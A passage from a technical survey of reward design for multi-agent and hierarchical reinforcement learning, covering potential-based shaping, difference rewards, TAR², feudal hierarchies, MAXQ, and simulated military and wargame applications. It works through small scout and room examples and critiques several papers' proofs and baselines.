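| Steps back to the middle | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Steps towards A | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Reaches A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Discounted total | 2.0 | 3.8 |

Scout 2 receives −0.7 despite following its order, but this does not reduce its total reward, because the new order leaves it with 3 points of shaping reward still to collect instead of 1. The total from the first step onwards is $-0.7 + 0.9 \times 3 = 2$, the same as $1.1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2$ without a change of order. An algorithm whose value estimates take the order as an input can learn this, although the jumps in reward add noise until the estimates are accurate.

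Using the old order for both potentials in the step where the order changes removes the jump, but it gives scout 2 an extra 1.8. If the commander's orders respond to where the scout is, the scout may be able to trigger a new order with each step. Moving back and forth between the middle and the next cell, with the order switching every time, would be worth about 11.5 under this faulty version, compared with 5.6 for going straight to B, including the arrival reward of 4. The back-and-forth problem therefore returns even though each separate order has a proper potential.

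Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, give the general rule for potentials that change over time:

$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t).$$

Each potential has to be the one in force when the agent was in that state. The sum then cancels as before, and the best policies and equilibria stay the same. Devlin and Kudenko gave agents random potentials that never settled, and report that these guarantees held in both single-agent and multi-agent tests, although some researchers had thought that the potential must settle before the agent can. But a changing potential no longer matches any set of initial value estimates, so it can keep influencing exploration throughout training. *MARS-RA* (2026) relies on the guarantees for changing potentials because the scores it adds for each agent's contribution change during training.

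The guarantee for the subordinate does not extend to the commander. The subordinate cannot choose its first order, so $-\Phi$ at the start is a constant for it, but the commander can change this term by giving a different order. With the distance potential, an order to a site three steps away adds 3 to the subordinate's shaped return, while one to a site one step away adds only 1. A commander trained on its subordinates' shaped rewards would therefore earn extra reward for choosing distant sites. Training it on $G$ without the shaping avoids this.

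### Supervisors that shape rewards and choices

A commander can also compute the guidance itself. In Zhu, Zhang and Lesser (2013), in *Combining Dynamic Reward Shaping and Action Shaping for Coordinating Multi-Agent Learning*, 729 agents on a grid receive tasks, and each agent either does a task itself or forwards it to a neighbour. Every group of nine has a supervisor, which periodically collects reports on its agents' queues and exchanges summaries with neighbouring supervisors. It then sends down two kinds of guidance:

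- A rule forbids certain actions in certain situations, such as adding a task to a queue that is longer than the group's average.
- A suggestion encourages or discourages an action with a strength between −1 and 1.

If a group's average queue is 10 and a neighbouring group's is 6, the supervisor suggests forwarding tasks to the neighbouring group with strength $4/10 = 0.4$. The suggestion is weaker for agents farther from the boundary between the groups.

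An agent can use this guidance in two ways. *Action shaping* changes its choices directly. With full receptivity, a suggestion of 0.4 raises the probability of an action from 0.5 to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. *Reward shaping* changes the reward the agent learns from, so the same suggestion turns a reward of −10 into −6. The agent's receptivity to suggestions in a state falls as it visits that state more often, and reaches one half after 1,000 visits.

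The table gives the average time to complete a task when work arrives at the edges of the grid. The last column comes from Zhu and colleagues' technical-report version of the paper.

| Guidance | Learning stabilises at | Task time at 12,500 | Task time at 20,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,500 | 45.9 | 32.2 |
| Action shaping | 15,000 | 33.5 | 29.1 |
| Reward shaping | 12,500 | 28.4 | 25.6 |
| Both | 8,500 | 27.6 | 28.3 |

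Action shaping helps sooner because it changes behaviour immediately, while reward shaping must first change the agents' value estimates. Using both gave the fastest start, but reward shaping alone was ahead by time 20,500. The late differences between using both and using reward shaping alone were within the margin of error when work arrived at the centre or in a corner.

The shaping rewards here are multiples of the immediate reward, not differences of potentials, so the equilibrium guarantee does not apply. The part based on suggestions fades with experience, but in the published formula the part based on rules does not. When a rule applies, it cancels a positive reward or doubles a negative one. If keeping a task is sometimes right even with a long queue, the shaped reward can continue to discourage it.

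### Shaping a difference reward

The corridor example gave Scout 2 its difference reward on arrival and used a potential to guide it there. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi, Kudenko and Tumer, 2014) combined these two methods, difference rewards and shaping. The shaped reward still agrees with $G$ as long as the designer computes the difference reward over the whole episode.

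A designer can also use the counterfactual, the team's result without the agent, as the potential. The agent still receives the team reward, and the equilibria don't change. The designer doesn't have to invent a potential for the task, but still has to calculate or estimate the counterfactual.

### Splitting a late team reward

Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, try to get both kinds of feedback from a single team reward $R(\tau)$ that arrives at the end of an episode $\tau$. A neural network divides it first over time steps and then over agents:

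$$r_{i,t} = w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\; w^{\text{time}}_t\; R(\tau).$$

The time weights add up to 1, as do the agents' weights at each step, so the pieces add up to $R(\tau)$. The network uses the episode's final observations and actions when assigning credit, and approximates each agent's contribution in a way similar to a Shapley value.

On three football tasks and three simulated battles, TAR² learned faster and reached higher returns than other methods of redistributing rewards. In the football tasks, it did at least as well as training on rewards that the environment supplied at every step. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier version, which beat the other redistribution methods in a battle of five against six but did not beat training on the environment's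 step-by-step rewards. Leaving out the final outcome or the normalisation made learning less stable.

Kapoor and colleagues also claim that TAR² preserves the optimal policy. Their proof adds $r_{i,t}$ to the original reward, assumes $\gamma = 1$, and uses the potential

$$\phi_i(s_t) = R(\tau)\sum_{t'=0}^{t} w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t'}\, w^{\text{time}}_{t'}.$$

The differences between successive values of $\phi_i$ are the redistributed rewards. But $R(\tau)$ is the result of the whole episode, so it depends on what the agents do after time $t$. Two episodes that pass through the same state can therefore give it different potentials, which means $\phi_i$ is not a function of the state. Time-varying potentials do not solve this, because their value must be fixed when the agent visits the state. Over an episode, a valid potential adds the same total reward from a given starting state, whatever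 the agent does. TAR² instead adds $R(\tau)$ times the agent's overall share, and the agent may be able to influence both factors.

In the earlier example with the more distant site B, scout 1's Shapley share was higher at A (1 against 0.5), although $G$ was higher at B (6 against 2). If scout 1 also receives the team reward, as in the proof, its totals are 3 at A and 6.5 at B, so it goes to B. However, an agent that receives the team reward as well as its share can still prefer a worse plan. Suppose one plan earns the team 7 and gives scout 1 a 10% share, while another earns 6 and gives it a 40% share. Its totals are 7 + 0.7 = 7.7 and 6 + 2.4 = 8.4, so it prefers the second plan.

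Kapoor and colleagues also argue that redistribution leaves the direction of learning unchanged because it multiplies each episode's reward by a number between 0 and 1. But that number can differ between episodes. In the Shapley example, it is 1/2 for the result of 2 and 1/12 for the result of 6, which reverses the order of the two results.

With $\gamma = 1$, the claim does hold if each agent's overall share is the same in every episode. The agent's total is then a fixed multiple of $R(\tau)$, and the network can still vary how much credit each step gets. But it can no longer give an agent a larger overall share in the episodes where that agent contributed more. With $\gamma$ below 1, the timing of rewards can also matter. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 7 counts as 7 on the first step but only 5.10 on the fourth. The benchmark results are good evidence that TAR² helps agents learn from late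 rewards, but the proof does not rule out that it sometimes leads them to the wrong policy.

### Letting each agent learn its own shaping

TAR² trains its network centrally. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (AAAI 2026) tests DMARL-RSA, in which every agent learns its own shaping reward. In a task where three agents have to spread out over three landmarks, DMARL-RSA scored −24.20 on average, compared with −23.19 for independent agents without learned shaping (IPPO) and 1.92 for MAPPO, which uses a central critic.

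Learned shaping brought no improvement over IPPO, which is the more informative comparison for shaping because both systems are decentralised. The gap to MAPPO reflects the central critic as well as the rewards. MAPPO's positive score is also odd, because the reward in the standard version of this task consists of penalties for distance and collisions and cannot be above zero. MAPPO covered only 0.27 of the three landmarks on average, compared with 0.89 for DMARL-RSA and 0.96 for IPPO. The paper calls this a coordination paradox, but the systems may not have been scored in the same way. Until someone explains the positive score, the result is weak evidence that decentralised shaping falls far behind central training.

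## Rewarding subordinates for carrying out orders

A subordinate earns an *order-following reward* for fulfilling its order, whether or not the order served the mission. The commander is responsible for the team's result. Difference rewards, shares and shaping, by contrast, are all meant to give each scout a reward that reflects that result.

Suppose each scout receives 4 for being at the site it was ordered to and 0 for being anywhere else. This reward is local and never varies with the other scout's choice, so its learnability is infinite. Both scouts can share one policy, which is to go where they are ordered. If the commander sends scout 1 to A and scout 2 to B, $G$ is 7, whereas scouts with a shared policy and no orders average at most 4.08.

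| Orders to scouts 1 and 2 | Each scout's reward for obeying | $G$ if both obey |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 4 | 2 |
| A, B | 4 | 7 |
| B, A | 4 | 7 |
| B, B | 4 | 0 |

The scouts receive the same reward for following good orders and bad ones, so the commander has to learn from $G$ which orders are good. Once the scouts obey, the commander faces an ordinary single-agent problem with four actions, and trying each action once is enough. The scouts divide the work just as they do when the designer rewards scout 1 only for A and scout 2 only for B, but now the commander can change the division.

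The order-following reward is not aligned with the team objective in the sense used for difference rewards. If the commander sends both scouts to A, scout 1 could raise $G$ from 2 to 7 by going to B, but its own reward would fall from 4 to 0. A scout gets a higher reward for going to the right site only when the orders are right and the other scout follows them.

### Reward hiding and information hiding

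*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) describes a hierarchy modelled on a feudal estate, where each manager has complete power over the managers directly below and answers to the one above. A manager in the middle is therefore both a subordinate and a commander.

Under *reward hiding*, a commander rewards a subordinate for obeying an order even if this doesn't help with the commander's own task. A subordinate that fails to carry out its order gets no reward, even if its actions happen to achieve the commander's goal. In the example where both scouts are ordered to go to A, a scout that goes to B gets no reward even though this saves the mission.

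Rewarding subordinates for carrying out orders lets them learn before their commander gives sensible orders. Scout 2 can learn the way to B from any order to go there, including orders that send both scouts to B and leave the team with a reward of 0. Dayan and Hinton point out that the lower levels can become quite competent before the system has ever reached its overall goal.

Under *information hiding*, each level works only with the detail it needs for its own choices. A subordinate does not know what task its commander received from its superior, and that superior does not know how the commander divided the task. A commander does need to know when a subordinate has completed an order and the rough cost of doing so. For example, the scouts' commander needs to know which sites they reached but not which paths they took, and scout 1 does not need to know scout 2's order.

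Dayan and Hinton tested the design on a maze in which one agent looks for a goal at an unknown location. The top manager is responsible for the whole maze, the managers below it for a quarter each, and so on down to single squares. A middle-level manager can order a move north, south, east or west into the next region, or a search of the current region. Only one manager is active at each level at a time, so the test covers the effect of orders but not teamwork.

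In a 32 by 32 maze, the feudal system was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first because it wasted many moves on impossible orders and on searches in the wrong region. Later it learned much faster, because one high-level order could send the agent straight to a different part of the maze. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the system was again slow at first because it kept searching the old location, but it then benefited from having already learned how to move around the maze. Across mazes of several sizes, the feudal system overtook Q-learning after fewer iterations in the more complex ones. Dayan and Hinton warn that they made little effort to tune the learning settings, so the exact curves don't mean much.

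One drawback of this design is that subordinates have to learn to carry out every order their manager might give, including useless ones, so it suits environments where the task changes. How the designer divides the maze can also cause mistakes. For example, the trained system chose to go north from one square next to a barrier, although south was better. Dayan and Hinton were more concerned that a manager's coarse view may leave out details that determine what happens next, which can make a problem impossible to solve.

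### Commanding subordinates that do not yet obey

While the subordinates are still learning, the commander cannot easily tell how good its orders are. Suppose each scout goes to its assigned site with some probability and to the other site otherwise. An untrained scout ignores its order and goes to the assigned site half the time.

| How often each scout obeys | Average $G$ if the orders split the scouts | Average $G$ if both orders say A |
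|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 55% | 4.03 | 4.07 |
| 75% | 4.75 | 3.75 |
| 90% | 5.92 | 2.88 |
| 100% | 7.00 | 2.00 |

At first, all orders lead to the same average result, so the commander has nothing to learn. Between 50% and about 58%, sending both scouts to A is slightly better, so a commander that learns at this stage may have to unlearn that order later.

Dayan and Hinton deal with this by letting a manager update its estimates only if every level below did what it was told. In the scout example, the commander ignores every trial in which either scout disobeyed. In the remaining trials, splitting the scouts always gives 7 and sending both to A always gives 2, so the commander learns the right values from the start. While the scouts are untrained, it discards three trials out of four. Ten untrained scouts would all obey in only one trial out of 1,024, so the rule is much more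 practical in Dayan and Hinton's maze than in a large team. The rule can also make the commander too optimistic. If floods usually keep scout 2 from reaching B, the failed trips are left out of the average and the order to go there looks better than it is.

A commander can also learn from what its subordinate did instead of what it ordered. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes how FeUdal Networks, a neural-network version of the feudal design from 2017, does this with one manager and one worker. The order $g_t$ is a direction in which the worker should change the agent's state $s_t$. After $c$ steps, the manager adjusts its policy in proportion to

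$$\nabla d_{\cos}(s_{t+c} - s_t,\; g_t)\,\big(Q(s_t, g_t) - V(s_t)\big),$$

where $d_{\cos}$ measures how closely the actual change of state matches the ordered direction. The second factor is positive if things are going better than the manager expected from that state. In that case, the update turns the manager's future orders towards the direction in which the worker really went, and otherwise it turns them away from it. The manager can therefore learn something from a disobeyed order.

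### Feudal multi-agent hierarchies

Ahilan and Dayan extended the feudal design in 2019 to many workers that act at the same time. Their solution to early disobedience is simpler, because they train the workers first. The method, Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchies (FMH), works as follows:

1. The designer decides which agent is the manager, writes a list of possible messages and attaches a reward function to each one. In the navigation tasks, every message stands for a landmark, and the reward is minus the worker's distance from that landmark.
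2. The manager sends each worker a message. The worker observes it, so it can compute its own reward.
3. In the first 10,000 episodes, only the workers learn. The untrained manager sends messages more or less at random, which gives the workers practice with all of them.
4. The manager then starts to learn from the task's real reward, which the workers never receive.
5. In both phases, the manager repeats each message for several steps before it can choose another. In the main test, it held each message for 8 steps of a 25-step episode.

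Holding each order for several steps matters because an untrained manager otherwise keeps changing its orders. Suppose a scout stands halfway between two sites, each 10 steps away, and gets a random new order at every step. If it obeys perfectly, it takes 100 steps on average to reach either site. If the manager holds the first order, the scout arrives in 10. In Ahilan and Dayan's test with 12 landmarks, FMH without repetition did about as well as MADDPG, a method that gives each agent a central critic during training. Sending each message twice in a row greatly improved FMH. Repetition didn't help MADDPG, where messages don't set goals. Training the workers first helped FMH less than repetition did, and FMH still beat the other methods without this pretraining.

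The scaling test used the speaker and listener task, with the speaker as the manager and up to ten listeners. The comparison methods, MADDPG and DDPG, rewarded all agents based on the listeners' distances from their true targets. DDPG, which FMH also used, is a single-agent algorithm that each agent runs by itself. The scores are average rewards per episode after 100,000 training episodes, and the last column gives the score of a listener that moves to the centre of all the landmarks.

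| Listeners | Landmarks | FMH | MADDPG | DDPG | Going to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | −18.95 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

MADDPG did slightly better than FMH in the two smallest versions of the task, and with three landmarks it also converged in less than half the time. FMH had the advantage in larger versions. With ten listeners, the other two methods did worse than simply going to the centre would have, while FMH reached −8.96 and had not yet converged.

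These results support FMH as a whole more than they support order-following rewards alone. In FMH, the designer defines the messages, so each listener's messages refer to landmarks from the beginning. Under MADDPG, the speaker and the listeners have to develop their own code, which gets harder with more landmarks. Ahilan and Dayan therefore claim an advantage for FMH only where the manager has an adequate set of subgoals to choose from. Two smaller differences are that the MADDPG result for ten listeners comes from three training runs instead of ten, and that the FMH listeners shared one set of network parameters while the MADDPG listeners did not. Shared parameters can't be the main explanation, though, because the DDPG listeners had them too.

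### Leaving some costs with the workers

In another task, Ahilan and Dayan hid only part of the environment's reward from the workers. Three workers have to cover three target landmarks and ignore three decoys, but only the manager can see which are which. The workers are large, and each loses 1 point when it collides with another. In FMH, only the workers that collided received this penalty, and the manager learned from target coverage alone. In MADDPG and DDPG, all agents shared the penalty.

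FMH covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG, and agents trained with the other two methods collided over four times as often. Avoiding collisions is a good candidate for a local reward, since a worker can see the others' positions and avoid them without knowing anything about the mission.

The scouts' travel penalties can work in the same way. If scout 2 receives 4 for obeying an order to go to B and loses 2 for the trip, its net reward is 2. It obeys, because going to A would earn −1 and staying at the base 0. If the bonus were only 1.5, the trip to B would earn −0.5 and scout 2 would stay at the base. The bonus for obeying must therefore outweigh the penalties that the subordinate itself receives.

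The manager also learned to use differences between its workers. In one version, one of the three workers was faster. When one target was far and two were near, the trained manager always sent the fast worker to the far one. The workers' rewards contained no comparison of their suitability for each target, but the manager could learn which worker suited which target from the task reward.

The manager can also be a member of the team. In a small game that Ahilan and Dayan analyse, two players score 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Player X, the manager, first sends player Y a message naming one of the actions, and Y's reward becomes 1 for that action and 0 for the other. Y will take the named action whatever X does, so X takes the other one and the team scores 1. With $N$ players, the manager needs to send $N-1$ messages. Ahilan and Dayan also trained a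 manager that had to cover one of the targets itself, and this approach outperformed MADDPG and DDPG.

### Testing whether to hide the environment's reward

FMH combines hidden rewards with pretraining and repeated messages, so its results do not show how much the hiding contributes. Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025) tested this separately in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, HiMPo, hides the environment's reward from the workers and rewards each worker with its commander's *advantage*, rather than for obedience itself. The advantage measures how much better the outcome after the order was than the commander had estimated. If the commander expected a value of 10 and got 13, the advantage is 3. Spread over an order that lasted five steps, that gives the worker 0.6 per step.

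A worker that ignores its order can therefore earn a reward if the result is good, which Dayan and Hinton's version of reward hiding does not allow. The designer no longer has to define what counts as obeying each order. However, the reward depends on the commander's value estimates, so it is individual but not local.

Marzi and colleagues compared three rewards for the workers. The scores are average returns.

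| What the workers learn from | Foraging, easy | Foraging, medium | Foraging, hard | Sampling, 7 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's advantage | 1,467 | 1,221 | 1,168 | 121 |
| Advantage plus environment's reward | 1,682 | 768 | 381 | 117 |
| Environment's reward | 565 | 446 | 375 | 117 |

In the foraging task, ten agents can eat food for an immediate individual reward or deliver it to a fixed place, which lengthens the episode and can eventually bring a higher return. On the hard map, agents did little better when the advantage was added to the environment's reward. On the easy map, the combined reward had the highest average, although the ranges overlapped. In the sampling task, where robots earn rewards by visiting new cells, the differences between the three versions were within the variation between runs.

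Hiding the environment's reward made a large difference in the harder foraging tasks, where pursuing that reward brings subordinates a quick gain but undermines a better long-term plan. It made little difference in sampling.

### Delaying an opponent and sorting bits

Military simulations suit these methods because they already have a chain of command. *Leveraging Organizational Hierarchy to Simplify Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Ustun and Kumar, 2024) simulates a team that has to delay an advancing opponent until reinforcements arrive. The terrain is a network of 116 waypoints. The commander assigns a target waypoint to each subordinate and learns from how long the team delays the opponent. The subordinates try to reach their targets as quickly as possible while dealing with the opponents they meet.

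Averaged over 20 random seeds, the hierarchy with the best settings achieved 89.27% of the maximum delaying reward, compared with 76.37% for the best version without a commander. Liu and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and suggest that the commander helped by narrowing what the subordinates had to explore. The comparison can't separate the benefit of the order-following reward from that of having a commander pick the waypoints. Liu and colleagues mention that they varied the rewards to find out how closely subordinates should obey, but they don't give the results, which would have helped separate the two.

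*Feudal MADRL Frameworks* (Starken, 2024) reports the most lopsided result. In its system, FLIPPO, a leader assigns each follower a task and an area of responsibility, and the follower earns a reward for completing the task within that area. All agents learn with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. They have to change a random string of ones and zeros to maximize a score, which is the number of leading ones multiplied by the number of trailing zeros.

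FLIPPO solved 942 of 1,000 random strings when it always took its preferred action, and all 1,000 when it chose actions with some randomness. The four comparison methods, which ranged from a single agent controlling everything to fully independent learners, solved none.

The comparison methods scored between 0.83 and 0.99 on average. FLIPPO's perfect score of 196 is $14 \times 14$, which implies strings of 28 bits. A random string of that length has on average about one leading one and one trailing zero, and its expected score is about 1. The comparison methods therefore did no better than they would have by leaving the strings unchanged, and Starken writes that they failed to learn any policy.

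Baselines that learn nothing don't show which part of FLIPPO made the task easier. Rewarding the followers for small tasks that they can complete early in training might be enough to explain the improvement. A more useful baseline would give independent agents similar rewards for fixed areas and tasks, with no leader. If those agents also solved the strings, the leader's orders would be unnecessary for this problem, just as fixed roles are enough for the two scouts while their mission stays the same.

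Starken's 2026 doctoral dissertation adds a cooperative combat scenario against an adversary. Its abstract reports higher success rates than PPO without a hierarchy, and performance that holds up as the problem grows. It also notes that people can inspect the record of orders to check the system's behaviour. The full text is under embargo until August 2027, so the size of these gains is not yet public.

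### Room clearance and wargames

*Room Clearance with Feudal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Charlesworth, Millea et al., 2021) gives the clearest example of a local reward for following orders. Soldiers have to clear a building of enemies, and a cleared room stops counting as clear if it is unoccupied and connected to a room that isn't clear. The commander sees the layout of the rooms and tells each soldier which door to go through, or to wait. A soldier observes only its own room and its order. To complete the order, it also has to clear its room of enemies. It earns 10 for completing the order, loses 10 for completing a wrong one and otherwise gets 0.

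On a map with two soldiers, this system learned to clear the building in about 300 episodes. A learner that chose one combined action for both soldiers at every step needed more than 150,000 episodes and reached a slightly worse solution. That learner is a weak baseline, though, because it had to find long sequences of single steps with no reward until the whole building was clear. Much of the speedup probably comes from letting the commander plan in rooms and doors instead of steps.

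Separating the rewards made it easy to change the mission's priorities. In one scenario, the commander learned to clear the building quickly but usually lost at least one soldier. When Charlesworth and colleagues added a penalty for deaths to the commander's reward, it learned to keep all four soldiers alive by sending two into a room together. The soldiers' rewards for following orders did not need this penalty. However, the commander needed different orders for this scenario. The original orders named a door but left the timing to the soldier, so the commander could not coordinate when soldiers entered. Charlesworth and colleagues changed the orders so that a soldier first goes to the door and waits there for another order.

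On a realistic office floor plan with eight soldiers, the system made almost no progress. The soldiers rarely reached the more distant rooms, so they got little practice there. The commander could not distinguish a bad order from one the soldier had failed to carry out, as in the upper rows of the obedience table. Charlesworth and colleagues solved the map by training the soldiers beforehand with random orders in random rooms and, separately, by replacing the soldiers' learned behaviour with a simple script. Both methods gave the commander reliable subordinates from its first episode.

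Rood (2022), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning Through Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchy*, tried FMH on wargames with hexagonal maps and concluded that it did not reach the performance that large wargames require. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* reports that the manager saw the whole board and could assign any hexagon as a worker's goal. The workers saw only the 5-by-5 area around them, so a goal could lie well outside their view. Workers with this local view settled at about 20 reward points, while workers that saw the entire board reached 140. Rood could have reused the workers with the local view on maps of any size, whereas workers with the full view need new training for each size.

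In five scenarios, from two units against one up to a maze with three cities, FMH showed no sign of learning and did worse than both a scripted agent and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. Rood argues that FMH failed because the workers responded to their goals too unpredictably for the manager to learn which goals to set. The three-level hierarchy in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, which was partly a response to this failure, did not improve performance in its first tests either.

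## How subordinates' rewards limit what the commander can achieve

The workers in Rood's wargames responded to their goals too unpredictably for the manager to learn. But even perfectly obedient subordinates can limit a team's performance, because most orders leave some choices open, and subordinates make those choices according to their own rewards.

Suppose a subordinate is in a room with two doors, and its commander has to get it to a goal outside in as few steps as possible. The commander can only order it to leave the room, and under that order the subordinate loses 1 point for every step it spends inside.

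| Exit | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Far door | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The subordinate learns to use the near door because it loses only 3 points that way instead of 5, but the whole trip then takes 12 steps instead of 8. More training won't help, because the subordinate already leaves the room as fast as it can and the commander has no other order to give.

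Dietterich (2000) defines two standards of optimality in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. MAXQ splits a task into a tree of subtasks, each with its own policy. A hierarchy is *recursively optimal* if every subtask has the best policy for its own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. It is *hierarchically optimal* if its overall policy gets as much reward as any policy the hierarchy allows. In the example, the 12-step trip is recursively optimal and the 8-step trip is hierarchically optimal. Neither standard guarantees the best possible trip, because the hierarchy may rule it out. If a hatch in the floor led to the goal in 6 steps, but the designer had not given the subordinate an action for opening it, the 8-step trip would still be hierarchically optimal.

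The same gap appears in the scout example if the commander's only order is "visit a site" and each scout bears its own travel penalty. Both scouts go to A, although splitting up would also have satisfied the order and raised $G$ from 2 to 7.

MAXQ's learning algorithm reaches recursive optimality. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that a recursively optimal subtask is easier to reuse because it depends only on the local state. For example, a subordinate that always takes the nearest door can keep the same policy wherever the goal is.

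### Adding a reward for the right exit

A designer can change the subordinate's choice by adding a reward for where it ends up. Dietterich's definition already allows for this. The reward for subtask $i$ is

$$R(s' \mid s, a) + \tilde R_i(s'),$$

where $R$ is the environment's reward for the step and $\tilde R_i$ is a *pseudo-reward* that depends on the state $s'$ the step leads to. In the room, a bonus of more than 2 for the far door is enough to make the subordinate use it. The right size is harder to find if the subordinate can start from different places.

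| Steps to near door | Steps to far door | Total by near door | Total by far door | Bonus above which the subordinate uses the far door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 8 |

A bonus of 3 leads to the wrong choice in the second row, as does a bonus of 10 in the third. A bonus of 6 works from every starting position because the far door is 6 steps closer to the goal. The designer has to know the distances outside the room to set this bonus. If the goal moves, the bonus has to change and the subordinate has to be retrained, so the policy is no longer easy to reuse.

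The commander should not count the bonus in the team's result. With a bonus of 6, leaving by the far door is worth $-5 + 6 = 1$ to the subordinate. If the commander used that number, the whole trip would appear to be worth $1 - 3 = -2$, and the commander would choose it over an order that reached the goal in 6 steps. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) explains that MAXQ's algorithm avoids this by keeping two estimates for each subtask, one with the pseudo-reward to determine the subtask's policy and one without it as the subtask's value.

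An exit bonus doesn't solve the scouts' problem if they share a policy. A bonus of more than 1 for site B would send both there, and $G$ would be 0. The scouts need to go to different sites, so they need different orders.

### Giving finer orders

The commander could instead have two orders, one for each door. It would try both, find that the trip takes 8 steps through the far door instead of 12, and choose that door. The subordinate's policies stay reusable, since the way to the far door doesn't depend on where the goal is. However, the subordinate has to learn two policies instead of one, and the commander has more to choose from. With ten subordinates in such rooms, the commander has 1,024 combinations of orders if each order names a door, compared with one if the only order is "leave the room".

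*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested finer orders in simulated three-against-three engagements. With coarse orders, the commander chose only between attack and escape, and an attacking subordinate targeted the nearest opponent. With finer orders, the commander also chose the target. The table gives the percentage of episodes won.

| The commander's orders | Observes two opponents | Observes three opponents |
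|---|---|---|
| Attack or escape | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| Attack a named opponent, or escape | 63.7 | 48.2 |

Naming the target raised the win rate in all eight comparisons that the experiment allows, by between 4.7 and 12.8 percentage points. When a third opponent was added to the list of targets, the win rate fell from 63.7% to 48.2%. Much of this fall is probably due to the extra observations of the third opponent that the commander had to process, since they lowered the win rate by about 10 points even when the commander could not name targets. The fall is therefore only weak evidence that orders can become too detailed.

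### Behaviour that no order rewards

A commander can only combine the behaviours that its orders reward. The room-clearance commander, for example, could not time its soldiers' entries until it had an order for waiting at the door.

The name of an order can also be misleading, because the subordinate learns whatever its reward encourages. In the air-combat paper, the reward for the escape order consisted only of penalties, including 2 points for being destroyed. When the researchers added a bonus of 0.1 for every step an aircraft spent far from its opponents, the aircraft survived for slightly less time in training and suffered more defeats in evaluation. Twenty steps of the bonus cancel the penalty for being destroyed, so an aircraft could finish with a positive total even if it was destroyed.

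The follow-up paper, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead rewards the change in distance as a fraction of the map's size. This is the potential-based form without the discount factor, so an aircraft can gain only about 1 point from it over an episode, while it loses 5 for being destroyed.

### Orders whose value changes during training

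Even if the right order exists, the commander may stop giving it before the subordinate learns to carry it out. Suppose the subordinate can already find the near door, but its first attempts to reach the far one take 30 steps. The commander then estimates 12 steps for the near door and 33 for the far door, so it nearly always orders the near door. As a result, the subordinate gets little practice reaching the far one.

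Now suppose the subordinate does learn the way, perhaps because it practised during another task. The order is now worth 8 steps, but the commander's estimate is still 33. If each new result moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards it, the estimate after $n$ trials is

$$8 + 25 \times 0.9^n,$$

which first falls below 12 after 18 trials. A commander that tries the order once in 20 episodes needs about 360 episodes to discover that it has become the better one. A commander that has stopped trying it will never find out.

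Carvalho, Melo and Santos (2023) prove that learning can still succeed at every level of a feudal hierarchy. In AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024), Carvalho explains that the proof combines two results:

- The levels depend on each other smoothly. As the lower level's policy changes, the environment that the upper level faces changes with it.
- Q-learning converges in an environment that keeps changing, as long as the environment itself converges.

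Together these imply that Q-learning converges to the correct solution at all levels with probability 1. This might work because the levels can learn in order from the bottom up. Under reward hiding, the lowest level can learn its task while the commander is still choosing badly. Once the lowest level's policy settles, the level above faces a stable environment and can learn its own task, and so on to the top.

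The theorem reduces the concern about moving targets, but it covers only one agent that sets goals for a second instance of itself. With several subordinates, the lower level may never settle, as when both scouts keep switching sites together. The theorem also describes only long-run behavior, and convergence proofs for Q-learning normally require the learner to keep trying every action, whereas a commander that has dropped an order no longer tries it. Finally, each level converges to the correct solution for its own reward, so a subordinate rewarded for leaving the room quickly still learns to use the near door.

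### Training the subordinates first and freezing them

Ahilan and Dayan reduced the problem of moving targets by training the workers before the manager and holding each order for several steps. Both air-combat systems go further by freezing the trained low-level policies before training the commander, so a subordinate's learning no longer changes the result of an order.

Dietterich cites a proof by Sutton, Precup and Singh that learning with a fixed set of lower-level behaviours converges to a hierarchically optimal value function. But this is optimal only among the policies the hierarchy allows, and freezing the subordinates leaves fewer of them. If the frozen subordinate always takes the near door, the best result available is 12 steps, and the commander will converge to that. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat* acknowledges that its fixed low-level controllers may adapt poorly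 to new or fast-changing situations.

A scripted agent is also a kind of frozen subordinate. The dissertation *Mastering the Digital Art of War* reports no improvement from a hierarchy of learning agents in its first tests, but better performance from a hybrid system in which a learning agent made the high-level decisions and scripted agents carried them out. The two systems differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, but it is consistent with the experience with scripted soldiers in room clearance.

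### Choosing the commander's own reward

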